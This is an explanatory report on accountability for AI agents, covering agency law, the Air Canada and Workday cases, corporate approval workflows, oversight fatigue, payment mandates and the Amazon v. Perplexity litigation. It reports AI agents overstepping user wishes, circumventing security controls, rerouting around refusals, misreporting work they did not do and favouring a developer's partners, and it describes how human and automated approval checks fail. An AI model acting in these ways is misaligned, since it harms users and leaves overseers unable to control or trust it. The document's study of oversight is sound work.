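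Their first tool already exists. An AI agent usually acts through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and the receiving program can reject a request. The clinic's block on a sixth cancellation could work this way. It would enforce the limits of the agent's authority before any harm occurs, whereas the law usually responds after a human agent has exceeded them. The second tool is alignment training, which adjusts a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful behavior. Desai and Riedl would make loyalty another goal of this training. They also want agents to explain their actions in ways that help users prevent or reverse mistakes.

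An agent can be helpful and still favor somebody else, so loyalty deserves separate treatment. Riedl and Desai imagine a customer who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys the $450 one because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The customer stays within budget and may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

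These tools would have only partly helped Moffatt. The airline could have used an API to block late refunds, but the harm came from a false statement that Moffatt relied on before asking for any money. Making the chatbot take its answers about fares directly from the official policy would have been more useful. Including a link with the chatbot's explanation wasn't enough, since Moffatt reasonably didn't follow it.

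The Workday case is a harder test. An API can keep an applicant's date of birth from the ranking software, but the software may still infer age from a graduation year. Loyalty would not protect Mobley either, because a loyal screening agent serves the employer. Desai and Riedl criticize Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting the people agents deal with. They are right that these people matter, since Moffatt and Mobley were both outsiders to the principal-agent relationship. But the agency rules they emphasize mainly protect outsiders who enter into transactions, and the employers never made Mobley an offer. He needs discrimination law, and somebody also has to translate that law into tests of the software.

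Kolt would widen the set of interests an agent should serve to include those of other people and society. This would cover job applicants, but it gives engineers less specific guidance than a rule against secret commissions. Desai and Riedl object that Kolt's principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability are not concrete enough to build from. A requirement to compare rejection rates by age group before each release would be concrete and would serve Kolt's broader aim.

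### Developers behind the agent

An AI agent supposedly acts for its user, but Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that its developer, the company that designs, builds and markets it, continues to influence what it does in ways the user can't easily see. Lee calls such a developer a "shadow principal". Agency law has rules for an agent with two principals, but they work best when everyone knows about both and can object. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term more broadly, for platforms and advertisers as well as developers.

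Cheong and colleagues argue that the two-party model of principal and agent doesn't work for AI agents. Outsiders can persuade or bribe a human agent, but they can't directly change how the agent thinks. With an AI agent, every company in the supply chain can shape how it makes decisions, and the user then adds a request. This makes it hard to identify the principal. The user can't see most of these influences and usually has no contract with most of the companies.

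In the Air Canada case, the two-party model worked well enough. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that a traveler who books through an airline's own AI agent is at best a third party, even though the agent seems to be helping the traveler. The airline is the obvious principal. Moffatt was in the same position as that traveler and could recover without knowing about any developer. If an outside company built the chatbot, it had no visible role in the case, and any claim the airline had against it would depend on their contract.

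Workday has a lasting influence over hiring that applicants can't see, much as Lee describes, but the case weakens the claim that the law can't reach developers. Lin let claims against Workday proceed by treating it as a possible agent of the employers instead of as a second principal. That worked because a statute made agents liable and because Workday performs a recognizable part of the employer's job. The same argument would be harder to use against a company that supplied only a general-purpose model, since the employer delegated no particular task to that company. Lee doesn't see this as a reason to abandon agency law, and proposes adapting its existing tools to account for developers.

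The problem that Cheong and colleagues describe is likely to arise again when Mobley has to prove his case. Workday's customers may use different settings and job requirements, so an employer and Workday could each blame the other for a pattern of rejections. An applicant can't tell who is responsible without the settings, scores and logs, which belong to the companies. It took a court order even to find out which employers used the HiredScore features.

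Cheong and colleagues propose two ways to deal with this. Before any harm, statutes could give each company its own duties, as American law does for investment advisers and the firms that hold their clients' money. After a harm, courts could shift the burden of proof to whichever company controls the evidence, or apply strict liability to certain kinds of harm. If the burden shifted in Mobley's case, applicants would first have to show that the tools rejected older people unusually often, and Workday would then have to prove that a customer's settings were the cause. That would give Workday a reason to record those settings from the start.

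## Delegation and approval inside a company

Courts divide responsibility between companies after someone has been harmed, but managers within a company can divide the work of overseeing an AI agent beforehand, watch how well people do it and change the arrangement if it fails. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, has done this for a system that drafts research and analysis for internal reports. IMDA's framework includes the system as a case study.

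An employee chooses which sections the report needs. Three AI agents, working mostly one after another, gather information from source materials and write a draft in seconds, using templates that PwC keeps up to date. Four sets of people share the oversight:

- The use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need and suits its purpose. The owner remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the system properly.
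- The Technology Risk Management Team helps to assess security, compliance and other risks, and advises on controls, such as which data the agents may reach.
- The AI Factory, the in-house team that built the system, maintains it and its safeguards. It also watches for changes to the underlying model and manages updates, so that users don't have to.
- End users and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy, completeness and consistency with PwC's methods before anyone relies on it.

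Most of these duties go to people with the relevant knowledge. A tax specialist can spot a misread rule but probably won't notice that a supplier has replaced the model, so the AI Factory watches for that. Nobody in the clinic had the duty of watching for such a change. The specialists have a harder job because they have to catch whatever errors the other three groups let through, and they may also need the report finished by Friday.

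### The doer can change while one person stays accountable

In management, the person responsible for a task does it, and the person accountable for it makes sure the work is good enough and answers for the result. Many companies record these roles in a RACI chart, which shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Several people can be responsible for the same task, but the usual rule is to name only one accountable person.

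Suppose a junior analyst used to draft the market summaries and AI agents now do it. The manager in charge still decides who or what drafts them, how thoroughly the drafts are checked and when to stop using the system. The manager is accountable because of those powers, which have not passed to the software. If accountability lay with whoever did the task, a manager could escape it by automating the job.

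The manager's work does change, though. Unlike an analyst, the agents may not ask when they are unsure, so the manager has to arrange checks.

### Why shared losses lead to too little care

Naming one accountable person also helps with a problem that the economist Bengt Holmström analyzed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He proved that when people divide the whole result of their joint work among themselves, and nobody can tell how much effort each one made, no division gives all of them enough reason to make the right effort. The same reasoning applies when several parties divide a loss.

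Suppose the clinic, the software firm and the model developer each bear a third of any loss the scheduling agent causes. The software firm could run an extra test that costs 4 and reduces the expected loss by 9, which would leave the three parties better off by 5 in total. But the firm's own expected loss would fall by only 3, less than the test costs, so it skips the test. If the other two have similar precautions available, they skip them for the same reason.

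Changing the shares doesn't solve this. If the firm bears half the loss, its test saves it 4.5 and is worth buying. But the clinic and the model developer then bear a quarter each, so each saves only 2.25 by taking its own precaution.

In general, let *s* be the fraction of any extra loss that a party bears. The party will buy a precaution only if it costs less than *s* times the loss it averts. For every party to buy every worthwhile precaution, *s* would have to be 1 for each of them. But if two or more parties split the whole loss between them, their values of *s* add up to 1, so they can't all be 1.

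Holmström's remedy is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the whole. Each of the three parties could pay the full amount of any loss. A loss of 9 would then cost them 27 in total, with 9 going to the injured patients and 18 to an outsider, such as the state. Every party would have a reason to spend 4 on its precaution. However, the scheme would also punish careful parties, could bankrupt a small firm, and would give all three a strong reason to hide the incident.

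The result depends on nobody being able to tell who took care, so a better remedy, where possible, is to keep a record. If the record shows that the firm skipped the test, a court or a contract can put the whole loss on the firm, which would rather pay 4 for the test than 9 for the loss. The three parties could also split the cost of the test, each paying about 1.33 to save 3. Both arrangements require proof that the firm ran the test properly, which is a good argument for making test records part of the contract.

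A third option is to put the whole loss on the party that controls most of the precautions. The others then lose their reason to be careful, unless that party can check their work and make them pay for failures. The EU's new product liability rules let an injured patient claim the full amount from any one company. This helps the patient but doesn't solve the incentive problem. If the companies later split the bill equally three ways, each again saves 3.

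An employer has an advantage because it can observe its own staff and set their rewards, but it can still recreate the problem by accident. If four teams share the blame for a bad report and the specialists' bonuses depend on how many reports they finish, careful checking takes up a specialist's time and mostly benefits other people. The accountable manager has to notice this and change the targets.

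### Formal authority and real authority

The accountable person, or a reviewer acting for them, usually has the right to reject what an agent proposes. Whether this right has any effect depends on what the reviewer knows. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

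In their model, a manager and a subordinate each spend effort learning about possible projects. A manager who learns enough chooses the project they prefer. A manager who learns nothing accepts the subordinate's recommendation if their interests are close enough for this to be better than doing nothing. If the manager learns enough in one case out of ten, an informed subordinate effectively decides the other nine, even though the manager may have signed all ten.

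In the model, a closely supervised subordinate has less reason to look for good projects because they expect the manager to overrule them. This effect seems much smaller with software, since a rejection doesn't reduce its effort. The main drawback of supervising an agent is the time it takes the reviewer. Aghion and Tirole connect overload and urgency with greater real authority for subordinates. Both conditions are common with agents, since an agent can produce requests faster than anyone can read them and the job stops until somebody answers.

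A user who approves an agent's action may have authority over it in name only. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a coding agent that asks permission to run a setup script. The request is one routine-looking line, but approving it authorizes any code inside the script, so whoever wrote the script determines what the command does. The study found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent proceed automatically, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. Some reports had both problems.

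In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the relevant evidence. Adding an explanation of what the evidence showed as a whole was associated with a further, smaller fall and with faster decisions, although the size of this extra benefit is very uncertain. Reviewers who saw the explanation also approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

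Tencent, the Chinese technology company, told IMDA that its coding agent already explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. For a database backup, for example, it tells the user that the original data will stay unchanged. But a reviewer who relies on the explanation gives some real authority to the person or AI that wrote it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* therefore recommends linking every claim to evidence the reviewer can open, and marking any gaps.

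### What happens when people approve all day

A reviewer who gets 200 approval requests a day needs 100 minutes to read each one for 30 seconds. If the employer sets aside only 10 minutes a day for approvals, the reviewer has 3 seconds per request, which is enough time to click a button. The employer has therefore decided, perhaps without realizing it, that nobody will read the requests.

Sending more approval requests to a human reviewer can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. At 30 seconds each, 500 requests would take more than four hours. The second safeguard looks stricter, but it uses up the reviewer's attention on routine actions, so a dangerous action late in the day is more likely to get through.

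The best published figures on how people respond to an agent's approval requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, up from 93 percent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of these requests are probably harmless. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time, so they seem to pay more attention to the direction of the work than to its individual steps.

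Many users turn off approval requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the figure rises to over 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions.

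Anthropic interprets this rise as growing trust, but fatigue could produce the same pattern. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing agents' work because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review agents' code. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65 percent and fell for 35 percent. The effort reviewers put into comments suggested that the shift toward approval came more from habit than from a well-founded judgment that the agents had improved.

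High approval rates are a concern because people often approve dangerous requests too. Anthropic tested this by having a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check that used a separate AI model to review the agent's actions blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

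These testers worked in a practice environment and had no files of their own to lose, so the figures may exaggerate how careless people are with real work. Anthropic also sells the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But the gap is so large that these two factors probably don't fully explain it. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed.

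Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Other companies are moving the same way. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, says its automated review interrupts the user in only about 7 percent of chats. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking for approval doesn't work, but points out that Anthropic's check still misses 11 percent of dangerous commands.

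The check may miss more in ordinary use. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted. In the cases it missed, the check usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, someone who asks Claude Code to "clean up" a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to have its history overwritten. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

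The change also moves authority from the customer's staff to the agent developer, whose check now determines whether most actions go ahead. The customer may still be accountable for the result, so it should find out what the check blocks, add its own prohibitions where the product allows this, and keep human approval for the few actions where a mistake would be unacceptable.

### How oversight wears down the overseer

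Overseeing agents can tire people within a day, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it also gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires. The paper builds on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. At PwC, a specialist who spends three years correcting drafts may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

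Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, later versions may produce more such summaries, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely.

This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Much of the research it cites concerns older kinds of automation or people using chatbots, and some of it consists of programmers' own reports of being bored. Nobody has yet followed a large group of agent overseers for several years. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to keep up with a plan already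 in progress. This response is persuasive for agents that ask for approval at every step, but less so for a system like PwC's, which produces a document that a specialist can read at their own pace.

Some failures are also hard to see however alert the reviewer is. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how agents depart from what users expect when handing over a task. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, most of them concerned with coding or with running models at home. They read a sample, then used a language model to look for kinds of failure they had missed, and identified 23 in all. An automated classifier then found 4,367 posts describing at least one of them. It was rarely wrong when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of those that human readers found.

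Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common a problem is, so the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios about five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. The kinds rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). Getting around security controls, for example, had an average severity of 4.24 out of 5, and only 5 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it.

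These ratings show what users expect to notice, but the researchers didn't test whether they would. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who could only imagine it did, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the correlation.

Even an attentive approver can't stop an agent from taking a consequential step without asking, which is one of the serious, hard-to-notice failures in the study. Another is an agent reporting work it didn't do, so its own summary is an unreliable basis for approval. One participant had learned to inspect the actual code changes each time before accepting them. PwC's specialists could do the equivalent by opening the source behind each important figure.

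### Checking the people who check

A company can find out whether its approvals work. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how long they take, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from the rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that a supervisor also insert known mistakes to see whether the reviewer catches them, as does *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

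| Measure | Possible warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers almost never reject or change anything | A good agent gives them little to reject |
| Response time | Reviews get faster, or take no longer when the request is complicated | Experts can be quick, and anyone can leave a screen open |
| Differences between reviewers | One person approves far more, or far less, than colleagues | The unusual reviewer may be the only careful one |
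| Planted errors | Reviewers approve known mistakes | The planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |

The override rate is the easiest of these to collect and probably the least informative. Suppose 2 of the 200 daily requests are unsafe. A perfect reviewer rejects only those two and has an override rate of 1 percent, but so does a reviewer who rejects two requests at random and will usually miss both unsafe ones.

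A company can tell these reviewers apart by planting errors. If a supervisor plants one a day for 20 working days and the reviewer catches only three, the approval step isn't protecting the company. The planted request must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment, where only the text on the screen changed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying real cases. People with plenty of time first establish the right answers, then the company compares them with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

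All of this involves watching employees closely, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the data to judge people's general performance. They also warn that any measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on spending 30 seconds on each request will learn to wait that long before responding. The results are more useful for testing whether the workload is manageable. If reviewers catch only 3 of 20 planted errors, the person accountable for the system should first reduce the number of requests or give reviewers more time. Disciplining the reviewers alone would put them in the moral crumple zone, where the nearest human takes the blame.

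IMDA would keep human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. Suppose 20 of the 200 requests need approval, and fixed limits and automated checks handle the rest. The reviewer could spend three minutes on each of the 20 and finish in an hour, whereas spending half a minute on each of the 200 would take 100 minutes. When reviewers can't keep up, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. If nobody is available, IMDA says the action should not go ahead.

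A refusal also has to limit what the agent does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* discusses an agent that responds to a refusal by finding another way to do the same thing. This is helpful if the user only wanted to keep the agent away from one sensitive file, but a serious problem if the user objected to the task itself. An approval screen could let the reviewer specify which they mean. Mitchell and colleagues would also make the reviewer independent of anyone who benefits from approval. PwC could apply this to its riskiest reports by having a specialist from another project check them, though that person would need time to learn the background.

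### Google DeepMind's proposal for delegation

Sending fewer requests only works if something else chooses the right ones to send. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would build this judgment into how agents assign and accept work. Under its definition, delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and it requires clear limits and some basis for trust.

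Tomašev and colleagues take several ideas from the study of human organizations, including the "span of control", the number of subordinates a manager can supervise properly, and the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current agents have a wide zone, because they generally comply with anything that doesn't break a rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognize when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or refer to a person. "Free up Friday" is one example of an ambiguous request. For human reviewers, they propose letting routine steps through and requiring a written reason or a manual step when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

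Under "contract-first decomposition", the paper's most practical rule, nobody should delegate a task unless somebody can verify the result. A task that is too subjective or expensive to verify should be split into smaller pieces until each can be checked. PwC could have its agents extract revenue figures from company accounts, because another program can compare the figures with the originals. Whether the market is likely to grow is a matter of judgment, so a specialist would have to decide or examine the agents' reasoning closely.

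Tomašev and colleagues propose that when one agent passes work to a second, and the second passes part of it to a third, each should check the work of the agent directly below it. The second agent would send the first a signed report on the third's work and would be responsible for the third's mistakes. For long chains, they also propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person in charge for fresh authority. They would also use permission tokens that narrow an agent's access at each handover.

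A firebreak could solve part of Holmström's problem, because the party that accepts full liability has a reason to spend 4 to avert a loss of 9. But a company has to guarantee the agent's promise and have enough assets or insurance to honor it. Parties further down the chain will also take too little care unless their contracts make them liable for their own failures.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a design and report no experiments. They sketch additions to existing software standards, but only as illustrations. *AESP* (2026), a later design for agents that handle money, describes their work as conceptual and says they leave implementation open.

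Nobody has shown that splitting work into verifiable pieces keeps the overall result reliable. A market report can mislead through its choice of figures even if every figure is correct. The proposal also depends on agents knowing when to ask. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident, and in the experiments by Ji and colleagues, agents barely slowed down when there were signs that a mistake would spread. The proposal also leaves open how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors, which determines how many reviewers a company must hire.

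Checking everything to a high standard would also cost money, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury. They would set a minimum level of reliability for all users and make some checks compulsory, such as those on financial transactions and health data. A company could test much of the proposal on a small scale before paying for the rest. It could give half its reviewers the usual stream of requests and the other half only those the agents refer to them. It could then plant the same errors in both groups' work and count how many reach a customer's file in a simulated system.

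## A shopping agent between customer, merchant and platform

A company can decide for itself which of an agent's actions need approval. But a person who sends an agent to an online store also has to deal with a merchant, a platform and a bank, none of which received the person's instructions. Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy running shoes for under $150. The agent buys a nonrefundable pair for $190 from a merchant on a large online marketplace, and the customer finds out from the receipt.

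Under current US law, the customer probably has to pay the merchant. The agent developer could most easily have prevented the mistake, by making the agent block any order above $150. But the customer will probably bear the loss unless the merchant agrees to a refund or the developer's terms promise one.

### Whether the customer is bound

Two laws allow software to take part in making a contract. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) is a federal law from 2000, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Both define an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing that step at the time. The shopping agent fits this definition.

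Under E-SIGN, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN doesn't define when an action is attributable. UETA goes further, allowing two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was "the act of the person". A merchant can prove this in any way, including by showing that a login or other security procedure worked. UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and its acts as those of the person using it.

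The merchant can therefore argue that the order was the customer's, since it came from the customer's account and card through the customer's tool. The customer can reply that they allowed only purchases under $150, so this one was not their act. The merchant seems to have the better case, because a person shopping for the customer who overspent could still bind them through apparent authority, and the merchant had no way of knowing about the limit.

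The answer is not certain, though, because UETA's drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let electronic agents act autonomously, and their comments leave courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. UETA also leaves the terms of a contract to other law, so it doesn't determine whether the no-refund rule is enforceable.

### The rule on errors

UETA lets people undo some mistakes, but the rule suits a person who mistypes. Suppose someone means to order one pair of shoes from an automated store but orders ten, and the store gives them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They can avoid the order if they notify the store promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the shoes, and haven't used or benefited from them. The store can't take away this right by contract.

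The rule probably doesn't help the customer with the $190 shoes, because it covers an individual's error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and here the customer's own agent made the error. Many stores also show a review page before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct the order even if only software reads the page.

Other errors fall under the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. Courts rarely release someone from a contract because of that person's own mistake, unless the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or enforcement would be unconscionable. An order for $190 shoes at their normal price would not give the merchant reason to suspect a mistake.

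Another part of UETA's error rule could become more useful. If both parties agree to use a security procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. If a merchant agreed to check each order against a spending limit the customer had signed but failed to do so, the customer could argue that this rule applies. But the rule covers errors in transmission between the parties, and the merchant could respond that the order arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

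### What an agent's click on the terms means

To finish the order, the agent ticks a box accepting the merchant's terms, which include the no-refund rule and perhaps a clause sending disputes to arbitration. The click can bind the customer, because UETA allows a contract whose terms no person has reviewed. The customer never saw the terms and may not know the agent accepted any, so the click isn't informed consent in the ordinary sense.

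Contract law can bind people to terms they haven't read. American courts generally enforce online terms if the site gave reasonably clear notice of them and the buyer did something that clearly showed agreement. Courts haven't settled whether notice to the software counts as notice to the customer. If it always did, a merchant could put a harsh term where only a program would find it. A fairer rule would let an agent accept routine terms, such as the delivery method, but require the customer's own approval for unusual or costly ones. The developer can make the agent ask the customer before buying anything nonrefundable, even if no court has adopted that rule.

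E-SIGN is stricter when a law entitles consumers to information in writing. A company can then supply the information electronically only if the consumer agrees in a way that reasonably demonstrates they can open it in that form. An agent's click shows only that the agent can open it, but a company's failure to meet this requirement doesn't by itself make the contract unenforceable.

### What a signed mandate can prove

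A payment mandate is a signed digital record of what the customer allowed an agent to buy. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 other organizations. At launch, the protocol had three kinds of mandate:

- An intent mandate records the customer's conditions for a purchase that the agent will make while they are away, such as the product, the price limit and an expiry date.
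- A cart mandate lists the exact items and price. The merchant signs it to commit to the offer, and a customer who is present signs it to approve the purchase.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

The customer signs with a secret digital key, typically stored on their own device. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the record since.

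With an intent mandate, the customer could prove that the limit was $150 without relying on the developer's record of a chat. The launch version also had a setting to require a refundable purchase. A merchant that received the mandate could compare it with the $190 order and either refuse the sale or ask the customer to confirm. The bank could do the same if it received the limit.

But a signature doesn't prove that the customer understood the record. The agent has to translate "under $150" into a mandate. If it writes $200 and the customer taps "approve" without reading, the signed record will support the merchant. This seems a realistic danger, given how few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

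The table suggests who should bear the loss in four versions of the purchase, based on who could have prevented it. These suggestions are not the card networks' rules.

| What the records show | What went wrong | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant received a signed $150 limit and accepted $190 | The agent broke the limit and the merchant didn't check it | Developer and merchant |
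| The customer signed a $150 limit, but the merchant never received it | The agent broke the limit | Developer |
| The customer asked for $150 in the chat but signed a mandate for $200 | The agent mistranslated the request and the customer missed it | Mainly the developer |
| The customer signed a cart showing the shoes, the price and the no-refund rule | The customer didn't read it or had second thoughts | Customer |

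Google's specification for the protocol is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability, which leaves the networks to decide who pays. Visa took a similar approach when it introduced its Intelligent Commerce program in April 2025. Visa said customers would set spending limits and conditions, and that it would receive information about purchases in real time to apply those controls and help manage disputes. Neither company promised a refund whenever an agent misreads an instruction.

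The customer could also ask their bank to reverse the charge, but US payment law gives them little help. For debit cards, the official interpretation of the federal rules makes a consumer who gives someone access to an account fully liable for that person's transfers, even if the person exceeds their authority. This liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. For credit cards, federal law limits liability for unauthorized use to $50, but a purchase doesn't count as unauthorized if the person who made it had apparent authority. Both rules were written for people, and a bank could argue that an AI agent is a tool the customer used to make the purchase. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers the rules on unauthorized transactions and consumer payments only partial analogies for what an autonomous agent does.

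### Amazon v. Perplexity

A marketplace may not want a shopping agent on its site. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. In late 2025 Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). Amazon sued that November in federal court in California, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) recount in a legal alert. The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

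The companies also disagree about what an agent must disclose. In its complaint, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet's assistant as a person using Google's Chrome browser. Amazon argued publicly that outside services that buy for customers should operate openly and respect a store's decision whether to take part. Perplexity replied in *Bullying Is Not Innovation* (2025) that an assistant has its user's permissions and should be indistinguishable from the user.

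Amazon has a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for excluding them. A merchant that knows it is dealing with an agent can ask for a mandate or make its no-refund warning more prominent. But Amazon has its own shopping tools and could use the same information to keep out competitors. Perplexity made a version of this argument on appeal, while Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

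In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, as reported in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. Two appeals judges suspended the order later that month.

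On August 4, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon had shown the loss, but the panel thought it probably couldn't show the access. The hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the panel regarded the assistant as a tool, so the person accessing Amazon was the customer. The California claim failed for the same reason.

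The ruling depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and several other organizations stated in a brief that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The panel held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

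Amazon had relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The court held that users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told Power Ventures to stay out. The panel didn't think that case fully matched Amazon's, although the two look very similar. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and connects to the store from there might therefore get a different result, even if the customer notices no difference.

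Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then continued in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 21 that Amazon had amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. If Amazon can prove that the servers do more than the panel believed, it could argue that the August ruling rested on different facts. Amazon also blocked Muse, an agent from Meta.

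The ruling concerns access under two computer-crime laws, and the panel assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win, so it doesn't decide who pays for the $190 shoes. A merchant could still cite it to argue that an agent's acts belong to the customer. As Rijo points out, Amazon can also still set rules in its terms of service. The customer has agreed to those terms, and if they ban outside agents, Amazon might close the customer's account over software that Perplexity designed. The customer would then bear the consequences of a dispute between two companies, like a "liability sink".

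### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Congress could pass a law to settle the question of access. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on July 21, 2026. The bill is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

Warner had released a discussion draft in June, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). It would give customers the right to use an agent on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. In return, a company offering consumer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents:

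- protect customers' data and use it only for the service requested, never for advertising
- don't benefit themselves at the customer's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or go against the customer's directions or reasonable expectations
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records and show them to the customer on request
- pass their authority to another company's agent only with the customer's express permission.

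Customers couldn't waive these duties, even by accepting the company's terms of service. This would solve a problem that Cheong and colleagues and *Agents Aren't Agents* both raise, which is that contracts can strip away a legal agent's duties. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main duties in the bill as introduced.

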